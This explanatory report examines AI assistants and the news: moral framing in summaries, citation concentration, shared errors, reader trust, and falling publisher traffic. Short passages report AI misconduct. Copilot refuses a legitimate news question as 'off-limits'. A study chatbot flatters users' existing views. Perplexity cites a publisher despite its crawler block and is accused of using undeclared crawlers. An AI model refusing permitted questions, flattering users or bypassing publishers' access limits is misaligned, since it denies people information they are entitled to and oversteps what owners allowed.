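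Calm wording may also do less than its supporters hope. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) showed 179 Republicans opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. Replacing emotive words with milder ones didn't change how much they trusted the headlines or how willing they were to consider the views in them. In a second experiment, a model reframed the issue itself. Conservatives became more trusting and more willing to engage, and liberals didn't react against the change. But a reframed headline no longer makes quite the point its author chose. Calm wording can also be less engaging. In the browser audit, 80.3% of unclear articles got a clearer summary, but 78.0% of the most engaging articles got a less engaging one.

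The case for keeping anger in news summaries is that it can be a correct response to events. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan starts from a 1965 debate between James Baldwin and William F. Buckley Jr. on race in America and argues that anger at injustice can be fitting even when it doesn't help the angry person's cause. Daryl Cameron and Victoria Spring write in Boston Review that outrage can lead people to act together, and that treating anger as illegitimate could undermine its moral purpose. If an assistant removes anger from the news by default, readers don't get to choose whether to keep it and can't see what was removed.

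Summaries don't have to lose moral language. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) gave a model the morally charged words in an article and asked it to keep as many as possible in its summary. The summaries preserved more of the article's moral framing without getting worse overall.

A massacre is the hardest test of the case for calm summaries. Suppose soldiers shoot 60 villagers who are queuing for flour, and the army first calls the dead insurgents, then withdraws the claim. "Soldiers shot dead 60 unarmed villagers in a queue for flour, and the army at first called them insurgents" contains no angry word, but any reader would see that it describes an outrage. "Sixty people died in an incident at a food distribution point" is just as true, but it hides the crime. A summary loses little by dropping the adjectives, and a reader who has muted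 the war because the pictures keep her awake may be able to face the first sentence. But the summary must keep who did what to whom. In the first hours, though, nobody may know who fired, and naming the soldiers just to preserve the outrage would be premature.

Heated language matters less in a budget dispute than in a massacre, but the disagreement matters more. Suppose a government cuts housing benefit by 3% to pay for defence, and the opposition calls the finance minister a liar. Much of the insult is performance, and readers may judge the figures better without it. But the figures alone don't show why the opposition objects, whereas the facts of a massacre make the objection clear. The summary "Parliament passed a budget that adjusts housing benefit" leaves out that anybody lost money or objected. To understand the dispute, a reader needs the opposition's complaint that the government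 promised in March not to cut housing benefit, which is short enough to include in a summary.

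## Whether everyone ends up with the same account

A flattened summary is a fault in a single text, which a reader can spot by comparing it with the article. Homogenization happens across a population, when what different people read, cite and believe about the same event becomes more alike. Even a careful reader can't find it in one answer. If everyone near the invented Eastham hospital got the same full and fair report on its maternity ward, their news would be homogenized even though nothing had been flattened. If each household instead got a three-line summary that left out something different, every summary would be flat, but the households would not share one account.

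People can become alike in their sources, in the wording and framing of what they read, or in their beliefs, and one doesn't guarantee another. Neighbours who read the same report may disagree about whether the ward should close, while readers of rival newspapers may get the same framing because both papers printed the ministry's press release. Researchers have measured similarity in sources far more than in beliefs, probably because links are easy to count.

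Assistants could cause homogenization or its opposite, fragmentation, in which each person gets a different account and people have too few facts in common to discuss the event. Accounts become more alike because millions of people use the same few models, but they also vary more because a model writes a fresh answer to each question.

### How to measure concentration

The usual measure of source concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

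HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) runs from nearly 0, when many small outlets split the audience, to 10,000, when one outlet has all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of outlets, which is how many outlets of equal size would produce the same HHI.

Suppose five outlets get 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of a country's news traffic. The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250, or 4.4 effective outlets. Now suppose an assistant gives the same outlets 50, 25, 15, 5 and 5% of its citations. The HHI is 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 25 + 25 = 3,400, or 2.9 effective outlets. The citations are about 1.5 times as concentrated as the traffic.

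One assistant's HHI doesn't measure how alike the whole public's sources are. A second assistant could have the same citation shares in reverse order, with 50% going to the smallest outlet, and its HHI would also be 3,400. But if half the public used each assistant, the outlets would get 27.5, 15, 15, 15 and 27.5% of all citations, and the combined HHI would be about 2,190, slightly below the traffic's HHI. The effect on the public depends on how much the assistants differ and how evenly people are split among them.

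### What the citation counts show

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, by Peter Carragher and Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University, compares citations with traffic. It uses ownership records for news sites in 77 countries and citation counts for seven AI systems. The main citation data cover five systems' answers to questions that Google lists under "People also ask". The table shows the ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration in the median country.

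| System | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Grok's citations were more concentrated than traffic in 51 of 76 countries, and Gemini's in 65. A smaller test used questions from real users and added Perplexity and GPT-4o. It gave ratios of 1.60 to 1.76 by outlet, though with wide margins of error.

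Popularity only partly explains which outlets the systems cite. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by citations and by traffic, and found a median correlation of 0.51 between a system's ranking and the traffic ranking. If popularity were all that two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but they correlated at 0.65. Something besides popularity leads different systems to the same outlets, most likely practical factors such as whether a site is free to read and open to crawlers.

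Citation counts are a poor measure of attention, though. By one estimate that Carragher and Carley cite, people click about one AI citation in twenty, so most attention stays on the answer. The counts also give a link supporting an aside the same weight as one supporting the main claim. Assistants cite only a few pages in each answer, which makes some extra concentration unavoidable. The main set of questions came from a commercial company, was mostly in English and leaned towards the United States. "People also ask" questions probably include few about events of the past day.

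In October 2026 Paramount bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and raised the concentration of American news traffic, as measured by the HHI, by 9.9%. For comparison, Carragher and Carley estimate that the index would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic went through Google's AI Overviews and readers followed the citations. But readers mostly don't follow the citations, so the 33.3% is better read as a measure of how much Google's selection of sources differs from the sites Americans now visit than as a forecast.

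*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed conversations from March to May 2025 on a website where people compare two AI systems' answers to their own questions. The 12 models, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, produced 366,087 citations, of which 9% went to news outlets. The top 20 outlets got 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Reuters alone got 22.8% of OpenAI's.

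Yang found that models from the same company cited very similar outlets, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical shares. Between companies the scores were only 0.11 to 0.58. This may be compatible with the high agreement between systems that Carragher and Carley found, because Yang's score depends mostly on the few most-cited outlets, whereas a ranking gives small outlets equal weight. The systems may broadly agree on which outlets are worth citing but differ in which they cite most often. In a 2026 test of six assistants, Suzgun and colleagues also found that the assistants relied on different sources.

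The companies' models cited outlets with similar political leanings. Yang scored outlets by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter, and right-leaning outlets got between 0.3% and 1.2% of each company's news citations. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets rather than left-leaning ones. When people compared two answers that both cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets measurably affected which answer they preferred, so companies have little commercial reason to cite a wider range of outlets.

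### Licences and blocked crawlers

Some of the concentration comes from agreements and refusals that users never see. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers and the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, in none. It used the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3% and the Daily Mail in none. Gemini also left out the BBC, but Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5% of answers and Perplexity in 36%.

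OpenAI pays the Guardian to use its journalism in ChatGPT, while the BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, publishers could at the time keep their work out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google's search results, but they couldn't do the same with AI Overviews. That would explain how the BBC could be missing from Gemini but lead in AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity says it respects publishers' instructions and has tightened its agreements with other companies that crawl for it.

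The licence can't fully explain the Guardian's prominence, since the paper also led on Gemini, whose owner isn't a party to the OpenAI deal. The Guardian probably benefited on both assistants from being free to read and from the BBC's absence.

Canada offers a rough check, because its publishers had no licensing deals with AI companies and the largest were suing them. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four companies' models about 2,267 Canadian stories with web search turned off. The models recommended news outlets 6,845 times, and 63% of those recommendations went to CBC News, the Globe and Mail and CTV News. The Toronto Star, an important newsroom, got 133, and the Montreal Gazette got three. Most of the recommendations came from Claude, which tends to suggest an outlet when it doesn't know the answer. The results therefore reflect which names the models had learned, but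 they show that a few outlets can dominate even without licensing deals.

The Canadian evidence also shows that an answer's links are an imperfect guide to its content. With web search on, the models covered the distinctive reporting in paywalled articles nearly as often as in free ones (64% against 70%), mostly because other sites had carried the same stories. A reader can therefore learn what the Toronto Star found without seeing its name, and an answer may draw on reporting from more newsrooms than its links suggest.

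Whether British readers' sources have become more alike depends on what they are compared with. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen (2026) calculated concentration scores (HHIs) from IPPR's figures and compared them with British data from 2017. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than search, social media, news aggregators or direct visits to news sites had been. Nielsen warns that the 2017 figures came from tracking real people and the new ones from test prompts.

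A high HHI also doesn't identify the top outlet. The BBC got 41% of the news links in AI Overviews, which adds 1,681 points to the index. But the BBC also gets about 40% of British news traffic, by Carragher and Carley's estimate, so a person who moves from news sites to AI Overviews may not see a very different mix. The Guardian, ChatGPT's top outlet, got only 27% of its news links, which adds 729 points, yet ChatGPT's selection is further from what British people read. IPPR also found that the sources "can change overnight", as they would if a company signed a deal or a publisher lifted a block.

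### Wording and framing

Assistants can make people's writing more alike even when they improve each person's work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which help from ChatGPT made individual short stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Judging the stories one at a time would miss this loss of variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenization as reduced diversity across users' outputs, whether in claims, examples or phrasing.

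*Habermolt* (2026) reports on a platform where AI representatives debate on people's behalf. The representatives' opinions were more alike when they hadn't first interviewed their users about the topic. Opinions based only on what they already knew of their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.649 after an interview. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began identically. Opinions from representatives that people ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), so using more models may not restore the variety. However, the people who gave interviews may have differed from those who didn't, which could explain some of the gap.

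These experiments concern what people write with an assistant's help, not what they read in its answers. But when people use assistants to post about an event, others read those posts, and readers who see forty similar ones may take them for forty people's separate conclusions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) suggests making assistants differ more from one another and having people work more closely with them, going back and forth on a text instead of requesting a finished one.

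### Beliefs

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether advice from a chatbot makes people's choices more alike or more different. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting or opposing public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI model, and everyone made a final choice.

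The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the side the user already leaned towards than against it. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions still shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chats to widen it. A version told to be more sycophantic reduced the convergence but didn't reverse it.

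This is a kind of homogenization, and on this evidence some of it is welcome. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so they were converging partly because they were learning. Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery and keep the information. The result may not carry over to heated political subjects, since an earlier experiment they review found that standard models did not change people's attitudes on four polarised issues.

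People also talk to one another after they talk to an assistant. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a politically neutral assistant shifted opinion more in groups of like-minded people than in mixed ones, possibly because it introduced a view those groups had lacked. If real people behave this way, an assistant could make the public's views more alike overall while reducing agreement within the most insular groups. But real members of an insular group might distrust the assistant, mock it or stop using it, and the simulated people do so only if the researchers program them to.

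### A different version for each reader

Assistants also give different people different accounts of the same event. Sometimes this is an error, as when Grok variously located a fake video of a ruined airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. Accounts also differ by design when a user asks for a simpler or shorter version.

In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. For each article, they had listed two to four pieces of information that a reader would need to understand its main claim, its context and how strong the evidence was. The rewrites always kept the article's main idea, but only about 75% of the listed information.

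The versions also didn't all keep the same 75% of the essential facts. The Jaccard distance between two versions is the share of their combined facts that appear in only one of them. If one version keeps facts A, B and C and another keeps B, C and D, the distance is 0.5, because two of the four facts appear in only one version. Between Gemini's versions for specialists and for people still learning the language, the distance averaged 0.323, so about a third of the essential facts that reached either group reached only one of them. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised the share of facts they kept by only about five percentage points.

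An editor at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she feared losing news as a "campfire" where people chat about what they have all heard. Her fear is reasonable, though the study measured texts, not conversations, and newspapers with different readerships have always reported the same event differently. The new difficulty is that two users of the same assistant can't easily tell that their versions differ and may assume they have read the same thing, whereas a tabloid reader knows that her neighbour reads something else.

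Accounts of the news can become more uniform and more fragmented at the same time. A thousand AI answers might all rely on the same three outlets, and so miss whatever those outlets miss, while each answer includes a different selection of the facts.

### When everyone is wrong together

The main argument against a common source is that it makes people's mistakes coincide. It starts from a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose 101 people must each decide whether a claim is true. Each is right 60% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least 51 of them are:

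P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. People who are individually not much better than a coin toss are collectively right 98% of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out.

Now suppose all 101 people ask the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and believe its answer. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because the majority is now right only when the assistant is. When the assistant is wrong, everyone is wrong, so no one is left to object.

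This effect doesn't require everyone to follow the assistant. In the table, some of the 101 do, and the rest judge independently, as before.

| People who follow the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

Ten followers make almost no difference because the others can outvote them, but forty are enough to decide nearly every result. About 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, which is close to the ten-follower case, but AI search summaries reach many more people.

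The argument depends on several assumptions, and the least realistic is the first, that people judge independently. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people share cultures, biases and information, and so make the same mistakes. The voters who thought that Sharpie pens had spoiled their ballots, for example, did not each reach that belief separately. Suppose that a common misreading leaves each person with only a 30% chance of being right on one claim in five, and that each has a 67.5% chance on the rest. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is almost always wrong about the misread claims, so it is right only about 80% of the time. Replacing that public's judgement with an assistant that is right 90% of the time would be an improvement.

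People also don't all use the same assistant. If they split evenly among three, each right 90% of the time and making mistakes independently, the majority of people would get the right answer about 97% of the time. Real assistants' mistakes overlap, so the figure would be somewhere between 90% and 97%. Suzgun and colleagues found that all six assistants they tested did worst in Hindi, where they relied on English sources, and the same planted claim can turn up in several assistants' answers.

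The majority's accuracy matters in a referendum, where the larger side wins, but in an evacuation each person acts on her own belief. Among 101 people judging independently, about 40 would wrongly think they could stay at home. If they all relied on the assistant, all 101 would leave nine times out of ten, and all would stay the tenth time. On average that saves more people, though a city might accept a worse average to avoid the risk of losing everyone at once. Having facts in common is also useful in itself, because neighbours can share cars or check on one another only if they have heard the same order.

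### Whether one shared system has to be worse

The theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on one algorithm, began with a model of hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, each taking its top remaining candidate. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can have good reason to use the algorithm even though together they would hire better people if neither used it.

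When two firms hire from the same algorithm's ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong. If two equally good rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on a fresh ranking is on average better than the second choice on the old one. When the shared algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own judgement, the loss of a second opinion therefore outweighs the gain in accuracy.

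A firm that hires a candidate takes her off the market, but a fact remains available however many people learn it, so news readers don't have to take a second choice as firms may. Reporters who use the same assistant to look for stories are more like the firms, since an exclusive is worth little to the second newsroom that finds it. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts bounds on the loss in this kind of model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". According to Hedden and Raghavan's account of such bounds, firms that choose freely get at least half of the best possible total.

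Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single system can do as well as many if it pools the information the many would have had. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. An algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose best, firms choosing separately did nearly as well, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate did worst. In the example of the 101 people, an assistant that asked all of them and reported the majority view would be right 98% of the time, and so would everyone who followed it.

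On this view, the range of independent reporting behind each assistant matters more than the number of assistants. An assistant that draws on thirty newsrooms with their own reporters could be more reliable than any one of them. If it cites thirty websites that all carry the same agency report, it has in effect one source, and neither its links nor its HHI would show this.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns exploration, meaning trying out options that look unpromising but might turn out well. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and never find out that it was better. Suppose this has a 20% chance of happening in a group that shares all its information. If three groups start with the same evidence but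 then learn separately, the chance that all three abandon the better option is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often than a single group.

A small newspaper could be overlooked in the same way as the unlucky option. If an assistant seldom retrieves the paper's work, few people will read or link to it, and the system will have little evidence that it deserves a higher rank. Somebody is more likely to find it when there are several independent systems and some people go directly to news sites. Hedden and Raghavan add that modern platforms deliberately test lower-ranked results, and that a small share of users who stray from the recommendations can be enough to keep everybody learning. The chatbot users CNTI interviewed still moved between chatbots, search engines and news sites, so some of that straying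 continues for now.

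## Trust, checking and the supply of reporting

People who move between chatbots, search engines and news sites help small outlets stay visible and catch some of the assistants' mistakes. Their visits also help pay for the reporting that assistants draw on. But the more they trust an assistant, the less reason they have to use other sources.

### Warranted reliance

Warranted reliance means trusting an assistant's answer as much as its accuracy on that kind of question justifies. The broadcasters' journalists, for example, found far fewer faults in answers about how many countries were hosting the World Cup than in answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. A reader who repeats the first answer to a friend but looks up the second is relying on the assistant about as much as she should. People can also rely on assistants too little, for example by ignoring a genuine evacuation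 order because a chatbot relayed it.

Readers rarely know how accurate an assistant is on a particular kind of question. They form their impression from answers they can judge for themselves, such as football scores, which assistants tend to get right. Their confidence then carries over to answers they can't judge, such as death tolls, which the assistant reports in the same tone.

Checking also finds fewer errors as an assistant improves. If each check takes two minutes, a reader finds an error about every ten minutes when one answer in five is wrong, but only every 100 minutes when one in fifty is wrong. At that rate, most people would sensibly stop checking.

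If people check an assistant less as it becomes more accurate, each remaining error is more likely to be believed and repeated. Suppose a reader checks half of the answers when 20% are wrong, but only a tenth of them once 8% are wrong. Out of 100 answers, she used to believe ten wrong ones and now believes about seven. She is better off, but she now misses nine in ten of the assistant's errors instead of half, and she may repeat them to friends who have no link to the source. If the error rate had fallen only to 12%, she would believe nearly 11 wrong answers, more than before.

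The evidence that people check less over time is indirect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a working paper by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues, who followed 2,041 Americans as they took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023. These people used search engines as much as before for about 20 weeks, and then their searches fell by 21.7%. Searches with words like "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady. The researchers think people spent those weeks learning which questions chatbots handled well, and then stopped double-checking. That is plausible, but browsing records can't show whether a missing search was a skipped check or a question asked somewhere else.

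To check a claim in an AI summary, readers need to open its sources rather than just glance at their names. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's summaries with the pages they cited and found that the pages did not support 11% of the claims. The quality of the cited sites had little to do with whether their pages supported the claims.

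### Who trusts assistants, and who clicks

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of people said they trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Since users are about a tenth of the public, the 20% mostly reflects the views of people who have never tried getting news this way. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that the figure in Britain is 6%.

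People tend to use chatbots more in countries where they trust them more, and this link is much stronger than it is for social media. A single survey can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. It also can't show whether the trust is warranted. Readers have to give one answer about trust even if they believe chatbots about the World Cup but not about death tolls.

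Across 27 markets in the survey, 4% of people said they always or often click through to the original news source from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% use chatbots for news in those markets. Among those users, Tobitt reports the survey's own figure as 42%, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* explains the 4% correctly in the text, but its key points put the figure straight after the 44% of "active users" who trust AI news, so readers could easily think that only 4% of active users ever clicked. The gap between 4% and 19% mostly reflects how many more people use search for news. It doesn't show that chatbot users are less likely to click than search users.

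All of these figures are self-reported, and people may want to seem careful or misremember how often they click. The true rate among chatbot users is probably lower than 42%, though nobody has checked it against their browsing records.

Among people who click through from chatbots, 44% want to verify the news and 43% want to know more about the source, according to The Decoder. Both motives are more common than among people who click from search or social media. Wanting more detail is still the top reason, at 51%, but it is less common than among people who click from search (59%) or social media (60%). Chatbot users who click therefore seem to be doing some of the checking needed to justify relying on chatbots, but more than half of users don't click often.

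### What people do when a summary appears

Browsing records give a better picture of AI search summaries, which many more people see. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

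Pew's comparison doesn't establish that the summaries caused the difference, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people may settle many questions without opening a page even when there is no summary.

A randomised experiment gets round this problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks early this year. For a random subset, the extension silently removed Google's summaries and moved the other results up. On searches that would have had a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search and people who didn't made 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. On searches that had no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the drop.

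Many of the searches that ended without an outside click would have done so even without a summary. When summaries were shown, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when they were hidden. So the summaries prevented a visit to an outside website in about 18 of every 100 searches that showed one.

Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, and the other searches brought 0.63 clicks each, so clicks across all searches fell by roughly 15%. Participants were no more satisfied with their searches when they had summaries. In a later article on the study, Agarwal and Sen add that people who had summaries and clicked through stayed on the site no longer than those without summaries, although Google says summaries lead to better visits.

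The loss to Wikipedia looks smaller. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English articles with their German and French versions after Google launched summaries in the United States in May 2024. Visits from search to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. But only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. Google disputes the referral measure used, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

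News sites should lose less than 15% of their traffic to AI summaries, at least on breaking stories, because Google usually doesn't show summaries in searches for hard news. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches this spring and found summaries on 13.7% of them, and on a smaller share of the political ones. But summaries appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions.

### Falling visits to publishers

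Publishers' losses are much bigger than that. Google Search sent publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Ziff Davis, a large American publisher, reported a similar fall of about 37% last month, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026).

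Summaries alone are unlikely to explain a 40% fall in one year, since hiding them would have restored only about 15% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. That experiment covered only desktop computers. People have also moved questions from search engines to chatbots. But UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis by the marketing firm Seer Interactive that found the click rate fell by 41% in a year even on searches without a summary, for reasons nobody has established.

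Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chatbots bring in less than 1% of referrals, so they don't make up for the loss.

It is less clear whether publishers have lost readers overall. Search's share of North American publishers' pageviews fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Chartbeat says total traffic held steady (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). People came directly, through apps and email, or from other pages on the same site.

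Two other counts show large falls in total visits. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report that visits to top American news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*, describes a count of the 50 biggest American news sites in which visits fell by 37% from July 2024. Both comparisons exaggerate the decline because they start during a presidential election year, when Americans read more news than usual. Chartbeat's figures cover many kinds of publishers worldwide, which may hide a real loss among American news sites.

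### From fewer visits to worse answers

Some people fear that AI assistants will reduce the supply of reporting that the assistants depend on. If people get answers without visiting news sites, publishers earn less and pay for less reporting. Assistants then have less to retrieve, and their answers get worse.

There is good experimental evidence that AI search summaries reduce visits to websites, but how much further visits will fall is a forecast. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports a survey in which 280 media leaders expected to lose 43% of their search referrals in three years.

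Lost visits also reduce publishers' income, though by widely varying amounts. In Xu and colleagues' sample, at least half of the pages that Google's summaries cited carried display advertising, so losing a visit often means losing advertising income. Fewer visitors also means fewer potential subscribers. For example, a small local site that gets half its visits from search and all its income from advertising would lose 30% of its income if its search visits fell by 60%. A national paper that gets a fifth of its visits from search and half its income from advertising would lose only about 2% of its income if its search visits fell by 22%.

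In some cases, lost visits have led to less reporting. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Google's summaries existed for only the last of those three years, though. Job cuts also don't show which stories disappeared, since a newsroom might drop celebrity pages before council coverage. The closest evidence on output comes from outside journalism. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that people posted fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, after ChatGPT launched. Its contributors were unpaid, so reporters may respond differently.

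Assistants may then find less to retrieve, but this is still a forecast, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the whole loop only as something that could happen. If it did, answers would very likely get worse, because assistants already do worst when a search turns up nothing useful, and planted stories thrive where there is little reliable material. In the imaginary port explosion, without the local radio station's newsroom, an assistant answering at 10:00 would have had only the fire service's statement and the posts about a drone.

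### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Many people who read an AI answer would never have visited a news site, so publishers lose nothing when those people ask an AI. News aggregators have also helped publishers before. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which visits to Spanish news sites fell when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mostly sent people to articles, whereas an AI summary can answer their question without their opening one.

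Publishers were losing readers for reasons other than AI. Use of news websites and apps has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2020, according to the Reuters Institute, while interest in news has declined and social media and video have become the most widely used online source. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that publishers' direct traffic had been collapsing for some time and that AI is not the root cause. In Britain and the United States, the share of people using chatbots for news didn't rise this year.

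Press Gazette reports that publishers of lifestyle and practical material, such as weather and horoscopes, were more likely than others to lose traffic. This fits with the fact that Google tends not to show summaries for hard news. But news reporting could still suffer if income from lifestyle material helps pay for it.

Licensing could replace some of the lost income. The magazine publisher Condé Nast increased its revenue in 2025 through subscriptions, events and licensing deals, even as search shrank to 25% of its visits, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI companies. Agarwal and Sen point out that a licence fee may make up for lost advertising but doesn't bring a publisher new subscribers or information about what its readers want. Small publishers, which have lost the most search traffic, also can't bargain for the fees that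 large ones can.

Publishers can also refuse to let AI services use their work. In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let them keep their work out of its AI search features, and gave the company up to nine months to comply. Opting out won't bring back many visits if Google still shows a summary based on other sites. If many good publishers opted out, answers could get worse even if no newsroom closed, though Agarwal and Sen treat this as a conjecture.

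## Design choices that could make assistants more useful in a crisis

Two assistants with the same reporting can give answers of very different quality because their makers configured them differently. In an emergency, the settings that matter most control when an assistant answers or holds back and how it words unconfirmed claims. Most of the possible improvements have drawbacks.

### What the broadcasters want from an answer

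After their 2025 test, the BBC and the EBU published *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), which gives four requirements for a good answer to a news question and illustrates them with failures from the test.

| A good answer | A failure from the test |
|---|---|
| Is accurate and up to date | Copilot said NATO had 30 members, citing a 2023 article, when it had 32 |
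| Gives the facts and views a reader needs, with the right degree of certainty | Copilot cited a report of a radio debate but gave only one side |
| Separates opinion from fact | Copilot gave the White House's account of its tariffs as fact, though several economists had refuted it |
| Links to sources that support its claims and that readers can check | ChatGPT linked to pages on the Portuguese broadcaster RTP's site that did not exist |

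The toolkit also sets requirements for an assistant's general behaviour, and two of them conflict. An assistant should not sound surer than its evidence allows, but it should not refuse legitimate questions either. Copilot told a Norwegian journalist that the Frosta case, in which a village doctor was accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits", although it was one of the country's biggest stories. The toolkit does not rank its requirements. In an evacuation, being up to date should probably come first, since a well-sourced answer that repeats an outdated order can get somebody killed.

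### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that something is not yet known. An assistant can estimate how likely its draft answer is to be right and abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold. A higher threshold removes more wrong answers, but also some right ones.

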